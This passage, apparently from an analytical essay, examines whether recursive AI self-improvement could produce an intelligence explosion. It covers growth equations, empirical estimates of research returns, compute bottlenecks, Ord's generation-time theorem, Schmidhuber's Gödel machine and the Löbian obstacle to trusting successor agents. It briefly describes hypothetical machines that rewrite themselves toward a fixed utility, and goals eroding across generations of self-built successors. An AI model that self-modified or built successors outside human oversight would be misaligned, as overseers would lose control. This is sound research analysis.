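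But a laboratory with money will spend it on whichever shortage holds it up most, so it is likely to end up short of several things at once. This seems to have happened in AI. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an episode of the podcast Into AI Safety recorded in October 2025, the host mentions eight-figure signing bonuses for top AI researchers. Large technology companies were expected to spend almost $300 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Loosemore and Goertzel are probably right that experiments could be faster, but their argument doesn't show that a thousandfold speedup is possible.

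Loosemore and Goertzel need to assume that experiments won't slow research, because their answer to most of the other bottlenecks is that the machine can think faster. If its software is too complex to improve, it can move to faster hardware. A larger working memory might need a link between every two items, so 10 items would need 45 links and 100 would need 4,950, but the machine could still run its existing memory faster. They think electronics would give at least a thousandfold gain in speed because signals in the brain are so slow. Yet if experiments take up a tenth of research time and can't be sped up, thinking a thousand times as fast makes research less than ten times as fast. They accept that experiments could be a limit when they say that a thousand years of science might arrive in one year, provided that experiments don't hold it up.

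The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise bottlenecks outside the laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, so its effects could still be large. Narayanan's slides on the essay distinguish inventing a method, such as large language models, from building a product with it, such as a code editor, and from the later stages of early adoption, as when people make simple apps with AI, and adaptation. He sees a big gap between models and products, and warns that testing a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. Electric motors are a good precedent, since factories had to rearrange their machinery before they got the full benefit, which took decades.

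*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, argues against two claims: that AI will diffuse slowly, and that strict "speed limits" constrain AI progress. Slow diffusion matters less for an intelligence explosion, because a company that uses its own model to improve the next one doesn't have to wait for hospitals and law firms to adopt it. Slow adoption could still hold the company back indirectly, because it needs money and chips from the rest of the economy. Speed limits on research itself, such as the need for long experiments, would slow the process directly.

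### Physical limits

Thorstad's example of a physical limit is again Moore's law. Packing more transistors into the same space requires more energy, and the chip overheats. New chip factories cost billions of dollars. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and quantum effects make them unreliable if they shrink much further. One reader of Kruus's summary objected that energy costs have not risen faster than computation, which would have been the more serious problem. The reply was that the heat is hard to remove.

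Limits of this kind mean that growth will certainly end, but not necessarily near the human level. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a 20-megawatt computing centre uses a million times as much power. Machines may use that power much less efficiently, but nothing in physics seems to require a device to be as efficient as possible to reach our level of intelligence.

Ord points out that an intelligence explosion could stop long before it reached the limits of physics. The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may be far worse than the best program. Training data may also lack information that people have never written down. Any of these limits would shorten an explosion, and a low enough limit would prevent it. Thorstad shows that engineers are approaching the limits of one way of making chips. This is a reason to expect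 less from hardware, but it does not settle how much software could improve.

### Chess ratings and the scale of intelligence

If intelligence grew in proportion to computing power, steady growth in computing would be enough for exponential growth in intelligence. Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. His main evidence is *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso 2022), which studied five uses of computers and found that in each one, a fixed gain in performance required multiplying the computing power. Ten times as much computing power went with a gain of 242 rating points in chess and 246 in Go. It also went with an improvement of a third of a degree in three-day temperature forecasts, 6.7 points out of 100 in predictions of protein structure, and a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of BP's wells that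 found oil.

Chess shows why this happens. If each player has ten possible moves, a program has to consider 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Each further move multiplies the number of positions by ten.

As with the earlier chess figures, the straight line comes from the Elo scale, which is logarithmic. If we measure strength so that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths, a gain of 242 points multiplies strength by about four. The table applies this conversion to a single program as its computing power increases.

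| Computing power | Elo points gained | Strength | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 | 99.6% |

The last three columns describe the same games. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the rating gains a fixed amount, the strength quadruples, and the expected score gains less and less. Thompson and colleagues found that ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year over the whole history of computer chess. As Ord says, this could equally be called exponential progress, because the odds of beating any fixed opponent rose by about 24% a year, doubling every 3.2 years.

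Thorstad's claim that exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear growth in performance" depends on the scale used to measure performance. The claim still partly holds on the scale that directly gives the odds of winning. On that scale, a chess program's strength only quadruples when computing power rises tenfold, so chess programs improve more slowly than their computers.

Several of the other measures could not have risen exponentially for long. A score out of 100 can't exceed 100, and BP could not gain 43 percentage points three times. Thorstad also cites scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction errors fall as its size, data and computing power increase. Errors can't fall below a minimum, so gains measured this way must eventually shrink, even if the model's usefulness keeps rising.

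Chess also casts doubt on how much of the improvement is due to computing power. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess performance to it. Yet they mention a study according to which a modern program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue needed far more computing power to do that. Programs and computers improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate. A self-improving machine could improve its software.

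The underlying problem is that ranking systems by intelligence doesn't measure how much intelligence each one has. If we agree that system C is more intelligent than B, and B more intelligent than A, we could score A, B and C as 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 10 and 100, or 1, 1.5 and 1.6. All three sets of scores give the same order, but the gains are constant in the first, grow in the second and shrink in the third. For length or weight, we can determine which scores are right by putting equal objects side by side, but nobody has a comparable procedure for intelligence.

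This counts against Thorstad's other example. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he finds it implausible that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. That sounds absurd, but so would "25 times more intelligent", which is roughly the number of doublings, and neither figure has a definite meaning without a unit of intelligence.

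Defenders of the singularity have the same problem, as Chalmers admitted of his own argument. Thorstad is right to ask them which notion of intelligence they mean, and why more of it should make a machine proportionately better at designing machines. According to AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence as somewhere between meaningless and impossible. But a machine that outperformed every human at every intellectual task would rank above us on any reasonable scale, though "a thousand times human intelligence" may well be meaningless.

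In his interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad said that doubts about the word "intelligence" don't rule out the singularity. One could combine a hundred IQ tests, school exams and AI benchmarks, and ask whether performance on them will rise at an accelerating rate. The combined results would let us rank systems, but they wouldn't solve the problem of scale. Most tests have a maximum score, so a system that kept improving would appear to slow down as it approached full marks.

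Ord shows that if a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, its logarithm does too, so a change from strength to Elo ratings could not hide such growth, though it could hide growth that is merely faster than exponential. A scale with a maximum can hide even an infinite rise. For example, if a system makes mistakes less and less often until it makes none, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite, while its reliability only reaches 100%.

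The number of years between the first machine that matches a good chip designer and the first that outperforms the whole chip industry also doesn't depend on the scale. Loosemore and Goertzel partly avoid the difficulty in a similar way, by describing their thousandfold rise as making discoveries a thousand times as fast as people do now. The fifth objection then becomes a question about how much research a given amount of computing power can do, which chess ratings don't measure.

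### Slowing an explosion or preventing one

Thorstad doesn't claim to have shown that a singularity is impossible. Bottlenecks and physical limits would prevent one only if they took effect close to the human level. Ord describes a path on which they take effect later. As AI takes over more of the research, the generation time falls and growth speeds up. Once the generation time can't fall further, growth continues at a constant but very high percentage rate, then levels off near a ceiling, by which point the machines could be far above human level.

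Diminishing returns are a more serious threat to the singularity because they could prevent growth from speeding up at all. If each improvement increases the machines' ability to do research by less than it increases the difficulty of the next improvement, progress will slow down even if there are no bottlenecks and the ceiling is far away. We can't infer from the evidence on drugs, crops and chips whether this will happen in AI, because better drugs did not add to the research workforce as better AI could.

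In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that some defenders had retreated to a "weak" singularity hypothesis, on which AI reaches the human level without growth accelerating or AI becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than us. He considers this an entirely different claim. He is right that Good and Bostrom didn't argue for it, but weaker claims can still be important. In a comment on Harris's summary, Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested that "singularity" might mean the economy growing more than tenfold within a decade. That requires growth of about 26% a year, which need not accelerate once it has begun, and AI research running at only ten times its present speed might be enough to cause it.

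Thorstad acknowledged in the interview that researchers had built models that reach the opposite conclusion to his. He was more critical of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario by the AI Futures Project, and said that when he looked closely at its arguments "they really weren't there". But he declined to make forecasts of his own, and he criticised sceptics who say that AI will never do something that it then does six months later. His objections don't rely on such predictions, because AI could keep surprising sceptics every six months without its progress getting any faster.

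## Models of AI research carried out by AI

A better AI system can do more research, but the next improvement may be harder to find. Economists compare these two effects with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for technology in general, and most recent models of self-improving AI build on it:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. In models of AI, A usually measures efficiency, so it doubles when a system needs half as much computing power to do the same work.

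The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once technology has improved fourfold, the same researchers achieve half their original percentage growth. If β is above zero, growth therefore slows when the number of human researchers is fixed, and steady growth requires more and more of them, as in the history of computer chips.

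### When AI supplies the researchers

Suppose an AI system can do research as well as a person. Doubling its efficiency then doubles the number of copies that a laboratory can run on the same chips. If C is the laboratory's stock of computing power and the copies do all the research, L equals C × A in suitable units, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Ord notes that Solomonoff did the same in 1985. With C fixed, the outcome depends on whether λ exceeds β. If it does, the exponent on A is above 1, so the percentage growth rate rises as A rises, and growth is hyperbolic. If β is larger, the number of AI researchers still increases, but not by enough to offset the growing difficulty of the problems.

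The table shows both cases, with ordinary exponential growth between them. A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of ln 2 (about 0.69) a year, which would double it every year if the rate stayed constant. An exponent of 1.2 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and an exponent of 0.8 from λ = 0.4 and β = 0.6.

| Years elapsed | Exponent 0.8 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
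| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 14.7 |
| 5 | 13.9 | 32 | 368 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |
| 7.2 | 32 | 148 | no finite value |

The last column follows the formula 1/(1 − 0.2t ln 2)^5, which has a vertical asymptote at 1/(0.2 ln 2), or about 7.2 years. With an exponent of 0.8, A has risen 32-fold by then, its percentage growth rate has halved, and its curve has no vertical asymptote. After the first year, however, A is about 1.9 times its starting value with an exponent of 0.8 and 2.1 times in the last column, and nobody can measure the efficiency of AI research precisely enough to tell the two apart.

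We can't tell from fast progress which case we are in either. Doubling δ would bring the asymptote forward to 3.6 years, but it would also make the slowing curve rise twice as fast. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a different model, in which a "reproduction number" compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of research. Progress can be rapid while this number is still below the threshold of 1, and the number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate.

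### Estimates of the return to research

It is difficult to measure λ and β separately, but the ratio λ/β is easier. When technology grows at a constant rate, the effect of additional researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty, and λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. For example, if a field doubles its research effort every year and its efficiency quadruples, the ratio is 2. This ratio is the return to research, and a value above 1 means that λ exceeds β. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, while other authors use it for the ratio. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5.)

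Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this approach in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They argued that if AI systems could run the whole process of developing AI, the feedback might overcome diminishing returns even with a fixed number of chips. Their estimates of the return to research ranged from 1 to 4. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Tadepalli compared this range with earlier and later estimates and added a new one.

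| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling times against growth in inputs (Eth and Davidson) | – | 1 to 4 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Inference and training efficiency (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

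Most of the central estimates are a little above 1, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. All the estimates describe research that people did, so they apply to AI researchers only if additional copies of a system contribute to progress the way additional people did.

A return above 1 doesn't determine how far an explosion would go, so Davidson and Houlden also modelled how much room software has left to improve. They guessed that an explosion in software alone would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

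Besides improving software, AI could help to design better chips or produce more of them, creating further feedback loops. In a later piece, Forethought put the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Loops that are each too weak alone can also be strong enough together to sustain acceleration. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and the loops through the economy added 0.4, the total would be 1.1, above the threshold of 1.

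*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition for explosive growth when advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity within six years. Although 5% is modest, complete automation of software research is a large step, which the simulation assumes rather than forecasts.

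### Is each new model a good enough researcher?

The equation with L = C × A applies only after AI can do all the research. Before that, the question is how much each improved model helps the people building the next one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to calculate how much help would be enough. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

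They measured models by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of training raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. They estimated that efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. The feedback would therefore sustain an acceleration only if each gain of 4.5 points at least doubled a laboratory's research output, which is an increase of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

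The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback was not yet strong enough.

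They thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. It also measures people's productivity at their own tasks, and research as a whole usually speeds up by less. If research had become only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point.

But the threshold could also be lower, or the recent gain larger, than they calculated. If the fourfold figure is correct but the first eight points brought no benefit, the last eight would have brought about 19% each, which is above the threshold. They also cite an estimate that efficiency, counting every part of the process, has been growing tenfold a year. If that figure is used and the others are unchanged, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7% per point, so even the average gain would exceed it. In a July note on the work, METR (2026) called the calibration "very loose" and said its two researchers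 could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Past gains in efficiency also came while companies were rapidly adding computing power, and many of the new methods help mainly in large training runs. In the extreme case, a better method would bring no benefit until a company had more chips, so AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips might invent methods that nobody could use. However, people may have found so many large-scale methods because growing companies needed them. If chips were scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as academic laboratories do.

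Cunningham and colleagues also point out that AI may get better at improving AI without getting much better at work whose results are harder to check. An acceleration might end early if it depended on improving only some parts of the process. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can become at most twice as fast, however good the programmer is.

### More researchers or better ones

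In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe, because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates progress that lets AI do a larger share of research tasks from progress that lets it do more work per chip on the tasks it already does.

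To sustain an explosion, AI has to become both more efficient at its existing tasks and able to do more tasks. If only its efficiency improves, the tasks that people alone can do eventually limit overall progress. If it can do more tasks but is no more efficient, the laboratory has to spread the same chips over more work, and the amount of AI labour stays the same. The slower kind of progress determines the outcome, so both need a return above 1.

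Tadepalli estimates a return of 1.07 for efficiency, the figure in the table. The estimate for the share of tasks starts from METR's time horizon, which is the length of tasks that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. If a system can do all tasks up to a certain length, the share left to people is the share of research work that consists of longer tasks. The 96 tasks in METR's test suite suggest that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. If people were doing 10% of the research, one doubling would leave them 4% and the next 1.6%. This estimate gives a return of 3.45 for the share of tasks, so efficiency looks like the more likely obstacle.

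When Tadepalli varied all the inputs over plausible ranges, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only efficiency improved too slowly. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the chosen ranges. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten.

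The 60% figure seems especially doubtful. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, and those tasks may not be typical of work in a laboratory. Much of the work that people still do might consist of judgements that no benchmark includes, such as which research programme to pursue for the next two years. The model also includes only the chips that run AI researchers, not the chips they need for training runs and experiments.

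### Can AI labour replace computing power?

If research needs a fixed amount of computing power for each idea, additional AI researchers will spend their time waiting for chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Researchers might, for example, design experiments more carefully or try ideas on small models first.

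Whitfill and Wu's model uses an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If σ is above 1, AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have started an explosion.

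The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded to prices between 2014 and 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies more than double their computing power per employee whenever its relative price halves, they are finding ways to use computing instead of people, and σ is above 1. If they increase it but don't double it, σ is below 1. The data consist of 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year.

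The first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58. At that value, halving the relative price of computing power goes with about six times as much of it per employee, so computing power and employees are good substitutes. But the largest models also grew much larger, and an experiment that was informative in 2016 might be of little use for understanding a 2024 model. The second version therefore used the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, and σ came out at −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, a thousand times as many researchers with the same number of large experiments would make no more progress than before.

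It is hard to choose between these results. If the first version were right, accounting for the size of the training runs should have left the estimate roughly unchanged, but it reversed the conclusion. The second version, however, depends on scarce data. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, although the second version is meant to measure how that number responds to prices. They admit that the second version's estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed over time. Even the figure for OpenAI is uncertain, since Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of the company's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments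 and only 10% to final training runs.

The second result might also be less of an obstacle than it appears. If researchers can predict how a method will work in a large model from a test a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays fixed, and a fixed advantage doesn't change the condition for an explosion. An AI system that kept improving at learning from small experiments could keep raising the ceiling.

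### A million researchers at once

Jones's equation allows for duplicated work, but it assumes that the proportional gain from adding researchers is the same at any scale. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers always make progress ten times as fast, whether the laboratory starts with ten or ten million. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this can't be right. No number of today's engineers could double the productivity of a factory that makes robots in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test each improvement before starting on the next.

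At any given time there is then a limit to how many researchers a project can use, and people or machines have to do research to raise it. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example. An explosion depends on how fast this limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the results from Jones's equation still hold.
- If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than technology itself improves, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
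- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

Copies of one AI system should be easier to coordinate than people, but they share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A little evidence comes from a test in which METR had an AI agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found some improvements cheaply, but its progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1% gain in speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. A single run on one problem can't show whether a larger group of agents would have duplicated one another's work or whether the agent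 had used up the improvements it could find. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed time, which would help to separate these explanations.

### Ord's theorem on generation times

Ord objects that these equations also treat improvement as continuous. A new system can't help with research until it exists, so improvement comes in rounds, which makes an asymptote much harder to reach.

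If A starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with t in years, it reaches infinity after exactly one year. If A instead rises by A² at the end of each year, its first six values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This sequence eventually outgrows every exponential curve, but it is finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by then and each has added a finite amount. A continuous model can also grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in finite time, as in Kurzweil's double exponential, but only for a narrow range of equations. When improvement comes in rounds of fixed length, this is true of all faster-than-exponential growth.

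For an asymptote, infinitely many rounds have to fit into a finite time. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times of successive rounds, and let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be the levels that A reaches at the end of each. Ord's theorem is that A has an asymptote if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the levels A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on eventually pass every finite value and stay above it.

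The proof has three cases. If the sum is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so A is still finite then. If the levels never pass some value, even infinitely many rounds can't take A beyond it. If the sum is finite and the levels grow without bound, all the rounds finish within a finite time, and by then A has passed every level.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes time 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. The total time is infinite, so there is no asymptote. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01, which is only slightly less, and adds just 1/n to A. This produces an asymptote because the total time is finite.

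But the presence of an asymptote is a poor guide to how dramatic the growth would be. If the times are in years and A starts at 1, the system without an asymptote reaches a number with more than 600 digits after four rounds, or about two years and one month. The system with an asymptote has gained only about 10 after a decade, and its asymptote is about a century away. Over the next few years, the system without an asymptote is therefore much more worrying.

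### Phases of an explosion

Suppose people double the efficiency of AI once a year, and AI then takes over more and more of the work, so that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doublings would take 1, 0.9, 0.81 years and so on, and if this pattern continued without limit, efficiency would become infinite after ten years. However, physical delays probably keep the time between generations of AI above some minimum, which is why Ord expects growth to speed up, settle into a fast exponential and then level off.

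If a round can't take less than a month, growth is still faster than exponential for the first 24 doublings, which take about 9.2 years and multiply A by almost 17 million. After that, growth is exponential, with A doubling every month and so increasing by a factor of 4,096 each year. Finally, growth slows as A approaches a ceiling, perhaps because systems have become too large or complicated for their successors to improve.

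These phases assume that each round increases A by the same percentage. If each round instead added the same amount, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter. Ord finds the exponential version quite plausible, but it requires research to keep producing equally large percentage gains, and Thorstad doubts that it will.

### What a few years of measurements can show

In Jones's equation, one measurement of λ/β is enough to predict whether there will be an asymptote, because λ and β never change. Ord shows that without this assumption, no finite period of measurements is enough, because percentage gains might rise for years and then fall, or the reverse. Even steadily rising growth rates would not guarantee an asymptote. If an AI system improved by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on for ever, its growth would be faster than exponential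 but would have no asymptote.

Measurements are still useful, because a return well above 1 is evidence for an explosion, especially if it is rising, and a return well below 1 is evidence against one, especially if it is falling. Ord also suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times. If the time from one model to the next had fallen from a year to a month, for example, this would be more informative than another estimate of the return to research, because people would have much less time to notice a problem in one system before it helped to build another.

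### Efficiency and intelligence

Most of these models describe what Ord calls a "labour explosion", not an intelligence explosion. He thinks they still give a kind of lower bound, because the AIs doing the research could always work on becoming more intelligent too, and presumably would if it brought faster progress. Tadepalli seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a model of efficiency alone makes an explosion look too likely. But Ord is discussing models in which AI can already do the whole job of a human researcher, so more intelligence could only help. Tadepalli starts from systems that can do only part of that job and may need more intelligence to get any further.

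An explosion in efficiency might also fail to improve some abilities. Much recent progress has come from training systems on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Ord doubts that unlimited computing power would be enough where no such check exists. Tadepalli's estimate of capability depends on time horizons, but Ord suggests that even an infinite time horizon would leave possible weaknesses. Such a system would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's test, but it might still learn slowly from new experience or lack the creativity to find a new research direction.

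## The Gödel machine and the limits of self-modification

The economic models of AI research assume that someone can tell which changes are improvements. A program that rewrites its own code has to judge this itself, and a bad rewrite could damage the part that would detect the mistake. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites its code only after proving that the change is worth making. He called it the Gödel machine because, like Gödel's statement G, it refers to itself.

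### Proof before every rewrite

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave the program two parts that run side by side. One deals with the world, for example by steering a robot, and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms that describe the computer, the program's own initial code, what the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, which measures how well the machine can expect to do over the rest of its life. The searcher looks for a new piece of code together with a proof that

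u(run the new code now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

As soon as it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace any of its software, including the proof searcher.

The Gödel machine's main guarantee comes from having to prove that making a rewrite now is worth more than continuing to search. Suppose it has found a rewrite that would save an hour of computing a day but would rule out another, which it would find next week and which would save ten hours a day. Continuing to search is then worth more, so the machine can't prove the opposite from true axioms. (Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, which seems too weak because a consistent system can still prove false statements.) The comparison also covers any later rewrites that the first one leads to. Schmidhuber calls a rewrite that passes this test "globally optimal", but he means only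 that making it is better than waiting for another, not that it is the best possible program.

A Gödel machine's changes to itself are guaranteed to be improvements only as measured by its utility function, u, which need not reward intelligence. If pressing a lever forever maximizes u, the machine may delete its proof searcher and become stupid. Like Yudkowsky's paperclip machine, it would change its goal only if the change were better by the standards of its existing goal.

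A Gödel machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove useful. Gödel's theorem, which Lucas and Penrose used to argue that no machine can match a mathematician, implies that some truths can't be proved from the machine's axioms, and these may include truths about which rewrites are useful. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much with a rewrite either if its usefulness can't be proved. This is unconvincing because people constantly adopt software they have only tested. But he is right that some useful rewrites have easy proofs. To prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile, the machine only needs to show that expected utility is higher with the change than without it, and doesn't need to calculate either value.

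A proof may also exist but take too long to find. The searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and gives each a share of its time that shrinks rapidly with the program's length. If the programming language has 64 instructions, a particular program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁶. On a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, 42 billion years could pass before that program runs its first step, about three times the age of the universe. Schmidhuber proves that his method is as fast as possible apart from a constant factor, but in this example the constant factor accounts for the delay. The machine could rewrite its searcher to remove the delay, but it would first have to use the slow searcher to find a proof that justifies the rewrite.

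### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Even with unlimited time, a machine that relies on proof has trouble replacing itself with a more intelligent one. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a consistent system of axioms and rules that includes basic arithmetic. Löb showed that, for any statement P, T can prove "if T proves P, then P is true" only if T can already prove P.

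For example, let P be "1 + 1 = 3", and suppose T could prove "if T proves that 1 + 1 = 3, then 1 + 1 = 3". This looks harmless, since it doesn't imply that T proves anything so silly. But Gödel's methods let us construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then 1 + 1 = 3". T could then prove each of the following:

1. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is a matter of simple arithmetic.
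2. Together, S and the fact that T proves S imply that 1 + 1 = 3. So if T proves S, then T proves that 1 + 1 = 3.
3. By our supposition, it follows that if T proves S, then 1 + 1 = 3.
4. Line 3 is S itself, so T has proved S.
5. So 1 + 1 = 3.

A consistent T therefore can't even prove that it would be right if it proved that 1 + 1 = 3.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-improvement in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider an agent that acts only when a formal system T proves that the action is safe, and that is deciding whether to build a more intelligent successor that follows the same rule. The agent can't check the successor's actions in advance because it isn't intelligent enough to predict them. Instead, it has to show that the successor will do only what T proves to be safe, and that whatever T proves to be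 safe really is safe. By Löb's theorem, T can prove the second claim only if it can prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones. So the agent can't prove that the successor is trustworthy, even though both use the same rules of proof. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this problem the Löbian obstacle.

An agent can avoid the obstacle if its axioms are stronger than its successor's. If it adds to T the assumption that T's proofs are reliable, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor can approve only a weaker one, so an agent that starts ten levels above T can have ten generations of successors, each able to prove less than the one before, whereas in an intelligence explosion each generation would be more capable than the last.

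The agent could also check the successor's proof before each action. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but the successor would still have to wait for the less capable agent to finish checking. Or the agent could approve only rewrites that do the same things faster, such as a better sorting routine, since these don't require it to trust any new reasoning.

The most natural solution is to give up certainty. Mathematicians can't prove that their axioms are consistent without assuming stronger ones, but they rely on the axioms anyway because nobody has found a contradiction. An agent could similarly trust its successor on strong evidence instead of requiring proof. The Löbian obstacle therefore doesn't prevent an intelligence explosion, but it does make it harder to guarantee that the last machine in a long series still has the first one's goals. If each step has a 99% chance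 of preserving the goals, they have about a 37% chance of surviving a hundred steps.

### Can a computer build something beyond computers?

Chalmers rejected Bringsjord's argument for a barrier to superintelligence. In *General Intelligence and Hypercomputation*, Bringsjord considers it too coarse to say that intelligence is information processing, and his argument depends on dividing machines into classes by what they can compute. Turing showed in 1936 that no ordinary computer can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. A machine that could do this would belong to a higher class.

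If an ordinary program A could write a program B that solved Turing's problem, running A and then B would amount to running one ordinary program that solved it, which is impossible. So a program remains an ordinary program however often it rewrites itself. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, similarly reports that a system could reach a higher level only with something like an outside source of answers.

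The reasoning about programs is correct, but as Chalmers replied, intelligence can vary enormously within one class. With enough memory, a computer from the 1950s could run Claude, though extremely slowly. The reasoning also doesn't rule out an ordinary computer designing a device of a higher class, if physics allowed one. For example, no ordinary program can generate truly random digits, but a program could design a circuit that gets them from radioactive decay.

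### The Darwin Gödel Machine

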